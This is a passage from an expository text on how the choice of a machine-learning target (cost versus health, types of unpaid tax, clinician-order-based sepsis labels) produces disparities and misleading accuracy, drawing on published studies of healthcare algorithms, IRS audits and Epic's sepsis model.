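The interviews show that these compromises happen and how people justify them, but not how common they are. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, and participants described projects they remembered. The researchers decided they had done enough interviews when the same themes kept recurring, which is a reasonable way to find the range of practices but not to measure their frequency. Only one of the 15 participants described abandoning a project over a flaw in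 the target, and that count can't be used to estimate how often this happens across projects.

Managers may also settle the target before data scientists have much say. In *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026) write that managerial priorities such as long-term cost savings often fix the target early, at the expense of what frontline staff need for their decisions. In child welfare, for example, case workers may care most about immediate danger, while the tool predicts whether someone will refer the family again in the long run. The study draws on fieldwork in an English falls-prevention programme, 22 earlier deployment studies and workshops with 15 practitioners. But Reinmund and colleagues make the claim about managers as a general remark, without citing a particular case or count, and they call their model provisional.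 The claim is compatible with the shifting targets at CarCorp, where a manager set the aim and the business team revised how to measure it as the data scientists ran into problems with the data.

### Using cost to stand for health

The best-measured example of a convenient target comes from American healthcare. Many health systems give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so they use commercial software to choose who receives it. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year.

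*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the tool's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was trained to predict and the patients' later outcomes, data that outside researchers rarely get. Their main sample was 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

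The tool used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. It did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider patients above the 55th.

The tool forecast costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

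The two findings are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues list likely reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat patients. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate the needs of people who get less care than they need.

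To measure the disparity, the researchers simulated its removal. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation used patients' actual health in the forecast year, which isn't available when a real model makes its predictions. To test the effect of changing the target, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. The table shows the results for the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

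| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group accounted for 41% more of the chronic conditions and 27% less of the costs. The choice therefore involved a trade-off, but a hospital whose stated goal was to help the sickest patients would have served that goal better by giving up cost as a convenient target.

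Cost was still a reasonable first choice. The programme was partly meant to save money, and it made sense to expect the largest savings from the patients with the largest future bills. Costs are also well recorded and easy to get from insurance claims, and non-profit hospitals and academic groups used the same approach. For an insurer planning next year's budget, total cost would be the right target. But evidence suggests that such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and raise spending on services such as primary care. Avoidable cost is therefore a better match, even for a hospital that cares mostly about money.

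Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions within the same score bands would have made it 26.9%.

Cost was a poor match for patients' needs from the start, and retraining could have widened the gap. Guerdan and colleagues observed in their 2023 framework that enrolling patients in a treatment programme can raise their medical costs while improving their health. A later model trained on those costs might rate these patients as needier even as their health improved.

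The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data for about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a combined 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The fix required health records good enough to build another label, but not a new kind of algorithm.

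### When several targets are defensible

Avoidable cost, chronic conditions and a mixture of the two can each reasonably represent the need for extra care. Some agencies routinely combine targets. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool for prioritising homeless people for housing adds up three predictions for the next 12 months: a hospital stay for mental illness, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits. The data don't determine how much each should count, so weighting them equally was a choice.

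Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained separate models to predict total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, using the synthetic version of the original patient records that Obermeyer's team had released. They then examined which patients could move into or out of the selected group if the weights on the three predictions changed.

The answer was nearly 5% of patients. For comparison, they kept to one target and looked at alternative models that were almost as accurate as the best one. Switching between those models affected only about 1 to 2%. In this dataset, then, deciding what to predict mattered more than fine-tuning the prediction, even though developers usually spend more effort on the second. (That last judgement fits the interviews, where performance had the firm cutoffs, but nobody has counted the hours.)

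However, when the researchers selected the top 10% of patients, more than half of the places went to the same people whatever the weights. A hospital can defend those selections without deciding which target is best. Who gets the remaining places depends on the weights, so setting them is a policy decision. One set of weights, 5% on total cost and 95% on chronic conditions, gave the highest share of Black patients while still capturing a reasonable share of each of the three outcomes.

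A manager who prefers cases that are cheap to handle could also choose weights that favour them, and hide that motive by truthfully calling every component reasonable. Publishing the results under several sets of weights would make this harder.

### Checking a convenient target against a scarce better one

A convenient target can be good enough, and a team can sometimes check whether it is. Guerdan and colleagues use "bridging" to mean predicting a readily available outcome and checking the results against a better measure that exists for only a few cases. Two of their participants had done this.

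One participant worked on an online maths tutoring platform and wanted to know whether rewriting the lessons had helped weak readers. The team had proper test scores from only a small fraction of schools, so they trained a model to estimate reading ability from how students worked through an early lesson, and checked its estimates against those scores. They then used the model for the other students and found that the new text helped those predicted to be weak readers a good deal.

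The participant could have pressed for more testing but thought it would take too much time from students' lessons. Forgoing it was convenient for the data team and also benefited the students. The participant added that the stakes were low because the model only evaluated lesson changes, and that a use such as university admissions might need a stricter check.

Bridging depends on whether the few cases with good measurements resemble the rest. If only well-funded schools run the reading test, a model that works there may misjudge students elsewhere. An overall check can also miss a failure that affects one group. Sicker patients cost more on average, so a hospital that compared cost with chronic conditions across all its patients would have found a strong relationship and might have approved cost as the target. The problem appeared only when Obermeyer's team compared Black and White patients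 with the same score.

If no better measure exists even for a few cases, a team can still check whether the target predicts other outcomes that should be related to it. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* recommends this test. The "work ethic" score passed a similar test, as it closely matched which students stayed in college and graduated. This result is encouraging, although money or family troubles could also affect both a student's grades and the chance of graduating.

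### When an extra input makes the flags worse

Organisations often cannot change the target, but they can choose the inputs. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove that giving a model every available input can be a mistake when the target is a proxy. The usual advice is to include everything, on the grounds that the model can ignore what doesn't help.

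Suppose two patients each have three recorded illnesses. Ms. D lives next to a clinic and sees a doctor often, while Ms. E lives far away and rarely goes. Ms. D will probably cost more next year because she uses more care. But Ms. E is probably sicker, since doctors found three illnesses in only a few visits and may well have missed others. A model trained to predict cost will rank Ms. D first if its data includes distance to the clinic. Without the distance, it will give them the same score, which is better than ranking Ms. D first.

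In general, let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the proxy, *Z* the input in question and *X* all the other inputs. The rule is to leave out *Z* if

Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) and Cov(*Y′*, *Z* | *X*) have opposite signs.

Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) is the covariance of *Y* and *Z* among cases with the same *X*. It is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. In the example, among patients with the same recorded illnesses, those who live further away tend to have lower costs and greater need. The proof assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with *Z* for any given *X*. Under that condition, leaving out *Z* never increases the mean squared error in predicting *Y*, and usually reduces it.

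The harm comes from inputs that help the model predict the proxy's errors, so the rule isn't a reason to prefer small models in general. If the proxy equals the true outcome plus random noise unrelated to any of the inputs, adding inputs improves predictions of the true outcome or leaves them unchanged.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried the idea on the same synthetic patient data. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 inputs, and another from only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tested, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. It also selected more Black patients. Both models had the same flawed target, so a hospital that had to use cost as its label could still have improved its flags by leaving out those inputs.

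The rule is hard to apply when nobody has recorded *Y*. A team can calculate the proxy's covariance from its own data, but it may have to assume the sign of *Y*'s covariance. Zanger-Tishler's team illustrated this with 25,918 felony arrest cases, using rearrest as the proxy for reoffending. Since nobody knows how many people truly reoffended, they simulated reoffending. Leaving out whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area improved the predictions if people arrested there were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, and worsened them if people arrested there were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

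They suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group where possible, even if the group is too small to train a model on. A hospital could ask doctors to assess a few hundred patients in person, including some who rarely come in, and compare how well each set of inputs picks out the ones who need help.

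## Tax audits and the cost of acting on a flag

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a small random group of taxpayers every year, which reveals the errors in their returns. Researchers can then compare which of these returns would have been flagged by models with different objectives. The IRS also records how long its examiners spend on ordinary audits, so researchers can estimate the cost of acting on a flag in dollars.

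### Audits by mail, in person and at random

About 70% of US tax audits take place by mail. In these audits, the IRS asks the taxpayer to prove a few claims, such as that a child lived with them, and generally disallows a claim if it gets no answer in time. In the rest, an examiner meets the taxpayer.

Many mail audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax a person owes, the government pays them the difference. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) puts the average cost of examiners' time at $23 for most returns that claim the credit and $370 for those with substantial business income.

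Mail audits are cheap for the IRS partly because many people don't answer. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn et al., 2022) cites a study of EITC mail audits in which up to 75% went against the taxpayer because the letter was undeliverable or the reply was missing or inadequate. Some of those people may still have been entitled to the credit. A mail audit also takes the taxpayer about 30 hours and costs them $643 in total, including the value of that time.

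Between 2010 and 2014, the IRS also audited about 72,000 randomly selected returns, checking each almost line by line. The sample overrepresented some groups, so researchers weight the results to represent all taxpayers. Ordinary audits reveal errors only on returns that the IRS chose to examine (the selective labels problem), so they can't show what the IRS would have found under a different rule. With the random audits, researchers can test any rule, even one that nobody has used, by ranking the returns with it, treating the top ones as flagged and adding up the tax that examiners found on them.

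Even line-by-line audits miss some evasion by the richest taxpayers. The simulations keep each person's return the same when the rule changes, but some people would probably file differently if they learned what the IRS was looking for.

### Three ways to rank the same returns

Suppose Mr. F's return is 90% likely to contain an error. Auditing it by mail would find $1,500 on average and cost $25. Ms. G's return is only 60% likely to contain an error, but auditing it in person would find $20,000 on average and cost $1,000.

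A rule that predicts whether a return is wrong picks Mr. F, and a rule that predicts the amount of missing tax picks Ms. G. A rule that divides that amount by the audit's cost picks Mr. F, because his audit finds $60 of missing tax per dollar spent and hers finds $20.

Black and colleagues compared all three approaches. They trained models on three-quarters of the random audits and tested them on the rest. They first used classification models, which predict the probability that a return understates the tax by more than $200, and then regression models, which predict the amount of the understatement. In both cases they flagged the top 0.644% of taxpayers (about 1.1 million people a year), which matched the average audit rate at the time.

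They tried three kinds of classifier. Linear discriminant analysis, which resembles the IRS's traditional method, adds up weighted features of the return. Random forests and gradient boosting combine many decision trees, so they can learn more complicated patterns. The table shows annual national estimates.

| Rule for choosing 1.1 million audits | Tax found | Audits finding no error above $200 | Cost to the IRS | Who gets audited |
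|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an error, linear | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $210 million | Roughly more people as income rises |
| Probability of an error, random forest | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $80 million | Lower-middle and middle incomes, nobody in the top fifth |
| Probability of an error, gradient boosting | $4.1 billion | 4.2% | $80 million | Mostly middle incomes, few in the top fifth |
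| Amount of the error, random forest | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $500 million | More people as income rises |
| Perfect knowledge of the amount | $29.4 billion | 0% | $330 million | More people as income rises |

The flexible classifiers were better at the task they were trained for. The random forest led to far fewer wasted audits than the linear model, but its audits found half as much tax and shifted from high earners to people with middle and lower-middle incomes. High earners misreport more often and by larger amounts, but their errors are harder to predict. A model can assign a higher probability to a small error on a simple return than to a large one on a complicated return, so ranking returns by probability can put the small error first.

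Audits selected by the predicted amount of unpaid tax found more than three times as much tax as those selected by the random forest classifier, and they shifted back towards high earners. But they would cost four times the IRS's average audit spending, which the researchers put at $125 million a year. They would also include about 260,000 people with no error above $200, compared with about 40,000 under the classifier. An agency that puts a high priority on not auditing honest taxpayers could reasonably prefer the classifier.

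Who gets flagged also depends on how large an error must be to count. When Black and colleagues raised the classifier's threshold from $200 to $5,000, the classifier focused even more on lower-income taxpayers. At $10,000, it flagged high earners almost exclusively and its audits found about $10 billion, but most of them found no error above the threshold.

They also tried keeping the $200 classifier but requiring it to select each income group for audit at least as often as any poorer group. This reduced revenue by only about $50 million, but selecting audits by predicted amounts still came much closer to what a perfect selector would choose.

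### Dividing by the cost of the audit

An audit by letter and an audit by visit differ in cost, which a limit on the number of audits doesn't take into account. Audits of the highest-earning tenth of taxpayers could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. Black and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a fixed budget of $125 million. They ranked returns first by the model's prediction alone, and then by the prediction divided by the cost of the audit.

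| Prediction | Tax found, ranked by prediction alone | Tax found, ranked by prediction per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an error, linear | $2.3 billion | $18.8 billion |
| Probability of an error, random forest | $3.7 billion | $19.0 billion |
| Amount of the error, random forest | $2.2 billion | $21.1 billion |

These totals are not comparable with those in the previous table because the number of audits can vary here. With a fixed budget, predicting the amount does worst in the middle column because the money goes to a few expensive audits. Dividing by cost greatly increases the tax found, whatever the model predicts. It also directs almost all audits at people with low incomes, even when the model predicts amounts.

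Ranking by return on cost therefore serves the stated goal, if that goal is to find as much unpaid tax as possible with a fixed budget. But it conflicts with what economists call vertical equity, which means treating people with different incomes differently, in appropriate ways. Black and colleagues take this to mean, roughly, that audit rates should rise with misreporting, which increases with income.

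The simulation probably exaggerates the advantage of cheap audits. The researchers took the costs from ordinary audits but the amounts of unpaid tax from the much more thorough random ones. A $23 letter asking about a child is unlikely to uncover hidden business income, but they counted it as finding everything a line-by-line examination would. They also left out the costs to taxpayers. At $23 each, $125 million would pay for more than five million audits, and the taxpayers audited would have to spend far more than the IRS did.

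### Overclaimed credits or all unpaid tax

Elzayn and colleagues kept the number of audits fixed and changed which kind of unpaid tax the rule for selecting them targeted. They began with about 148 million returns for 2014 and the 780,000 ordinary audits that followed. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first names, surnames and neighbourhoods. They calculated the difference in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers in two ways, one expected to give too low a figure and the other too high. Voter records from North Carolina, which include race, supported this expectation for taxpayers overall and for EITC claimants.

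The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap came from audits of people claiming the EITC. According to the *Journal of Accountancy*, the researchers found that Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but received 43% of EITC audits. A largely automatic process selected these returns without using race. The total amount of unpaid tax did not explain the gap either, since the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

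The researchers then trained one model to predict how much each claimant had overclaimed in refundable credits, and another to predict all underreported tax. They used each model to select 1.45% of claimants, the actual audit rate. The table gives the lower of their two estimates of the racial gap.

| What the model predicts | Tax found | Cost to the IRS | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
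|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed credits | $2.3 billion | $13 million | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| All underreported tax | $4.1 billion | $134 million | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Changing the target reversed the racial gap because the two models flag different mistakes. Overclaimed credits often involve a child the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim, and Black claimants made this error more often. One likely reason is that the rules can stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support that child.

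The law limits how much anyone can gain by overclaiming a credit; the largest possible EITC payment in 2014 was $6,143. There is no such limit on how much business income someone can hide, and the claimants who hid the most income were disproportionately not Black. Of the returns the credit model selected, 3% had substantial business income, compared with 93% of those the other model selected.

Audits aimed at all unpaid tax found 79% more money but cost ten times as much. They cost $121 million more and found $1.8 billion more, or about $15 for each extra dollar spent. Elzayn and colleagues also calculated costs from the hours examiners spent on the thorough random audits, which should overstate the cost of ordinary ones. By that estimate, the audits would still find about $6 for each extra dollar spent. Both estimates count the tax that examiners say people owe. The IRS would collect less,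 because some people would win appeals or not pay.

If the budget stayed at $13 million, the IRS could afford only about a tenth as many of the more expensive audits. To match the credit model, those audits would have to find almost six times as much per return as the full set did on average. Choosing the best tenth would raise the average, but probably not by that much. The better target therefore depends on whether the IRS can get more money for audits.

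### What policy explains and what cost explains

Elzayn and colleagues attribute much of the racial gap among EITC claimants to a policy decision to look for overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax. The details of the selection process are confidential, so their published evidence is indirect:

- Government documents describe the main EITC audit programme as looking for people who are not eligible for refundable credits.
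- The simulated credit model produces a gap of 1.75 percentage points, close to the actual 1.95.
- Real audits follow predicted overclaims much more closely than they follow predicted underreporting as a whole.

Cost does not seem to account for the whole gap. In another simulation, the researchers kept the share of audits going to returns with substantial business income at its actual level, which held the average cost of an audit roughly constant. The model that predicted all unpaid tax then selected more Black taxpayers than it had without this limit, but still fewer than the credit model or the IRS did. The researchers do not show that the IRS pursued credits because those audits were cheap, although that could have been one reason.

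Prediction errors also contributed. If the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed credits and by how much, the gap would be 1.08 percentage points instead of the 1.75 the model produced. Some of the records the IRS uses to check claims are less complete for Black taxpayers. For example, the birth certificates of children they claim are more likely to lack information about the father.

Cost may explain more of the general focus on people with low incomes. In 2014, the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than every other income group except people earning nearly $1 million. Black and colleagues found that ranking by return on cost produced a similar pattern, while the linear classifier did not. They didn't have the IRS's exact models or full procedures, so the similarity is only suggestive.

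The effect of budget cuts is consistent with this explanation. Between 2010 and 2016, the overall audit rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, but for people earning $1 million to $5 million it fell from about 8% to 2.2%. The IRS lost a larger share of the examiners who conduct audits in person than of those who work by mail.

Policy also affects the cost of an audit. Audits of low earners are cheap partly because the IRS chose to conduct them by mail and to treat a lack of reply as an admission. If the IRS had to follow up on every unanswered letter, a rule based on return on cost would flag fewer of these people.

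### The case for cheap audits

An agency with a fixed budget has to take costs into account. If the IRS had $100,000 and plenty of returns like those of Mr. F and Ms. G, it could audit 4,000 people like him and find $6 million, or 100 people like her and find $2 million. If it ignored costs, it would choose people like her, because each of those audits finds more, and it would have $4 million less for public services.

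It could also subtract the cost of each audit from the tax found. Mr. F's audit is then worth $1,475 and Ms. G's is worth $19,000, so she comes first. Subtraction makes sense if the IRS can get funding for any audit that more than pays for itself. Otherwise, division does. When Elzayn and colleagues subtracted expected costs, their results hardly changed, because an audit costs little compared with the tax it finds.

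Congress sets the IRS's budget, so the agency can't simply choose the more favourable calculation. Black and colleagues suggest that a larger budget could raise more revenue after costs and spread audits more fairly across incomes.

Checking refunds before paying them is also a legitimate aim. About two-thirds of EITC audits happen before the refund goes out, and holding back a payment is easier than recovering it from a household that has already spent it. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, reports that the rate of improper payments on refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, when improper payments totalled about $28.1 billion. The federal government has designated the EITC and two other refundable credits as high priorities for reducing such payments. If the stated goal is to reduce improper payments, a model that predicts overclaimed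 credits has the right target.

But delaying a refund can leave a low-income family without money for rent or car repairs, even if its claim is correct. The need to protect refunds justifies some of these audits, but it doesn't determine how many the IRS should conduct or whether it should treat an unanswered letter as proof of an error.

### What the IRS has changed

In September 2023, the IRS (2023) told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that its own work had confirmed the general findings on race. It promised substantially fewer mail audits of refundable credits in fiscal year 2024 and more attention to wealthy people, complex partnerships and large corporations. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. Its tests suggested this change would increase the return on audits and reduce the racial gap, which is plausible if prediction errors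 cause part of the gap. The IRS was also piloting two other ways of selecting EITC cases.

A year later, the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) described a further change. The IRS had been taking a fixed number of cases from some groups of returns, even though people who file early in the tax season differ from those who file late. For EITC returns, it now adjusts the selection as returns come in, to find the most productive cases. Whether this helps depends on what counts as productive. If the IRS counts an unanswered letter as a success, the system could select more people for audit who are unlikely to reply.

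The IRS has since lost many of the staff it would need for more complicated audits. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that the IRS collected $3.5 billion less from audits in the 2025 fiscal year, as thousands of auditors and other employees left. That figure doesn't show which taxpayers received fewer audits. But under a rule based on return on cost, the IRS would respond to a smaller budget by dropping the most expensive audits first, and those are mostly of high earners.

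In September 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the agency also had hundreds of uses for artificial intelligence and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

### Random audits as a check on drift

Random audits give the IRS a way to detect objective drift that most organisations lack. It could test its current selection rule on each new random sample and compare the tax the rule would find with the tax perfect selection would find. A gap that widened from year to year would suggest drift. The share of flagged returns that contain an error would not reveal this, since replacing the linear classifier with the random forest would raise that share from 87% to 96% while halving the tax found.

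Tax agencies also avoid a problem that hospitals face, where treatment can prevent the event that an alert predicted. An audit can't change whether last year's return was wrong. The IRS picks the random sample independently of its models' flags, so the flags can't determine which returns in the sample have labels. A model could still influence how people fill in their later returns.

A random audit of a simple EITC return costs about $264 in examiners' time, 11 times as much as an ordinary audit, and many of the people audited this way have done nothing wrong. The IRS carried out roughly 14,000 random audits a year between 2010 and 2014. For the 2014 tax year, random audits made up about 2% of all audited returns.

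## Sepsis alerts that learn from clinicians' own orders

Much of the evidence that a patient has sepsis comes from tests and treatments that a doctor ordered after suspecting it, so hospitals have no equivalent of a random tax audit, which can find an error that nobody suspected. A model that learns from doctors' orders can look accurate while flagging patients whose doctors are already treating them.

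Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Treatment usually starts with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But the early symptoms are vague, and the intensive care doctor Tom Valley says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that doctors still miss many cases. A sepsis alert is therefore most useful before anyone has started treatment.

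### How an order becomes part of a prediction

Suppose Mr. H arrives at the emergency department at 2 p.m. with a fever. At 3 p.m., a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) and a lactate test (high lactate can mean that organs are short of oxygen). At 5 p.m., lab results show that his kidneys are failing, and he meets the formal criteria for sepsis.

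A prediction system can use the doctor's orders as inputs, in which case they raise Mr. H's risk score soon after 3 p.m. The orders can also be part of the label, determining whether he is recorded as a sepsis case and from what time. If the system uses them in both ways, it is partly predicting the orders from the same orders. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, call this incorporation bias.

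An alert at 3:15 p.m. would look almost two hours early by the formal criteria, but the doctor would learn nothing new from it. This is label leakage, in which the model uses information that exists only because someone already suspected the outcome. The alert is convenient to act on, like the one for Mr. C on the night shift, because the doctor has already acted.

Suppose Ms. I has the same illness but no fever, and nobody orders any tests. A model that has learned to associate lactate tests with sepsis may give her a low score because she hasn't had one. If the low score reassures her doctor, the test may come even later. Prasad and colleagues call this an "awareness deadlock". They describe an earlier sepsis model whose developers replaced every missing value with −9,999, so a patient without a lactate test appeared to have an impossibly healthy result.

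The existence of an order can carry a lot of information. Among the 1,164 emergency patients whom Prasad and colleagues used to train their own models, 99% of those with sepsis had a lactate test, compared with 49% of the others. A rule that flagged everyone with a lactate order, without looking at the result, would have an AUROC of (0.99 + 0.51)/2 = 0.75. It would also be useless as an early warning. (The figure would be different on an ordinary day, because the researchers had added extra patients with low blood pressure who received antibiotics.)

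Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using only administrative data such as demographics and first-day charges. These charges show what clinicians chose to do. The models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to published results for models that used full medical records.

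### The first Epic model

Epic Systems sells medical record software that covers about 54% of patients in the United States. In 2018, it released a sepsis model that gives each hospital patient a score between 0 and 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. The model is a form of regression, which adds up weighted inputs. These included antibiotic orders.

The label used for Epic's sepsis model also depended on what clinicians did. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Both choices were convenient because hospitals already record bills and order times. But Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who evaluated the model, pointed out that "we know that clinicians miss sepsis".

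Their evaluation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), covered 38,455 stays at the university's hospital and used a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model sent alerts for 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. An alert was most likely to be useful for these patients.

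Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about how to define sepsis and when it starts. By Epic's definition, the model did roughly what its developers had trained it to do, so this is a target mismatch rather than objective drift.

### Counting only the scores that came before treatment

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model could identify patients with sepsis before their doctors did. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

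The researchers used each patient's highest model score before a cut-off time, because the hospital's system would send its first alert when a score crossed the threshold. They compared three cut-off times. Positive predictive value and sensitivity are for the hospital's own alert threshold, a score of 6.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
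| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first row includes scores from patients who already had sepsis, so it can't show whether the model predicts sepsis. In the last row, the positive predictive value is about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so flagging patients at random would have worked about as well.

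The last two rows differ so much because in 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. A Medicare quality measure encourages American hospitals to treat sepsis early. This policy is good for patients, but it also leaves more signs of clinicians' suspicion in the records for a model to pick up.

The AUROC depended on which order was used as the cutoff. When Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the first blood culture, it was 0.53. When they counted only scores from before the first order for fluids, it was 0.61, almost as high as with no cutoff. Doctors may order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so it is a more specific sign of that suspicion than an order for fluids.

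### How much of the fall came from the orders

A model also has less data early in a hospital stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when treatment began, and 79 when they met the criteria. The AUROC might therefore have fallen even if the model's predictions had not depended on clinicians' suspicions.

Kamran and colleagues checked this by dividing the sepsis cases into five groups by number of available orders. In every group, the model did worse when predicting before treatment than when predicting before the patient met the sepsis criteria, though the gap was smaller in groups with more orders. They also built a simple model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51.

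The performance of Epic's model fell by 0.15, and that of the simple model by 0.09. The simple model couldn't use orders, so its fall must have had other causes. If those causes affected both models equally, only about 0.06 of the fall in Epic's model came from its use of orders. This rough calculation suggests that much of that fall came from the difficulty of predicting sepsis so early.

Using each patient's highest score may also have made both models appear to perform worse. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours into their stay, while patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours. Many patients without sepsis therefore had more chances to reach a high score, which might explain how an AUROC could fall below 0.5.

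The model clearly relied on clinicians' orders to some extent, and it gave no useful warning before they acted. But another model that used mostly physiology gave hardly any warning either. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* therefore goes further than the evidence when it concludes that the first model "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology".

### Leaving the orders out

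Prasad and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by predicting sepsis at triage, the first assessment in an emergency department, before anyone has ordered a test. One of their models used only age, sex and vital signs, which staff record for nearly every patient. It had an AUROC of 0.77 on patients outside its training data. Adding staff's answers to three yes-or-no questions and whether the patient had a major long-term illness raised this to 0.83.

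These figures aren't comparable with Kamran's, because the patients and the definition of sepsis were different. They suggest that a model can be useful without any orders, at least for people who have just arrived. But staff have to answer extra questions, and the model leaves out test results that contain information about the patient's body.

Prasad and colleagues suggest that a model with such limited inputs might be best used to recommend a test. For Ms. I, it could prompt the doctor to consider measuring her lactate. The order would then be a response to the alert, and a second model could use the result.

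### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It differed from the first in several ways:

- The model consists of many decision trees combined, in place of a regression.
- The label follows Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and worsening organ function.
- According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the model relies less on antibiotic orders, although its inputs still include the medicines a patient has received.
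- Epic recommends that each hospital train the model on its own data before using it.

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that Sepsis-3 didn't exist when it developed its first sepsis model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits at four American health systems. Of these visits, 3.3% met the Sepsis-3 criteria. All four systems had tuned the model on their own past patients. The researchers counted scores up to the onset of sepsis and, in a separate test, only those up to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. To calculate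 the positive predictive value, they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases.

| Health system | AUROC before sepsis | AUROC before the first order | Positive predictive value | Median warning before the first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
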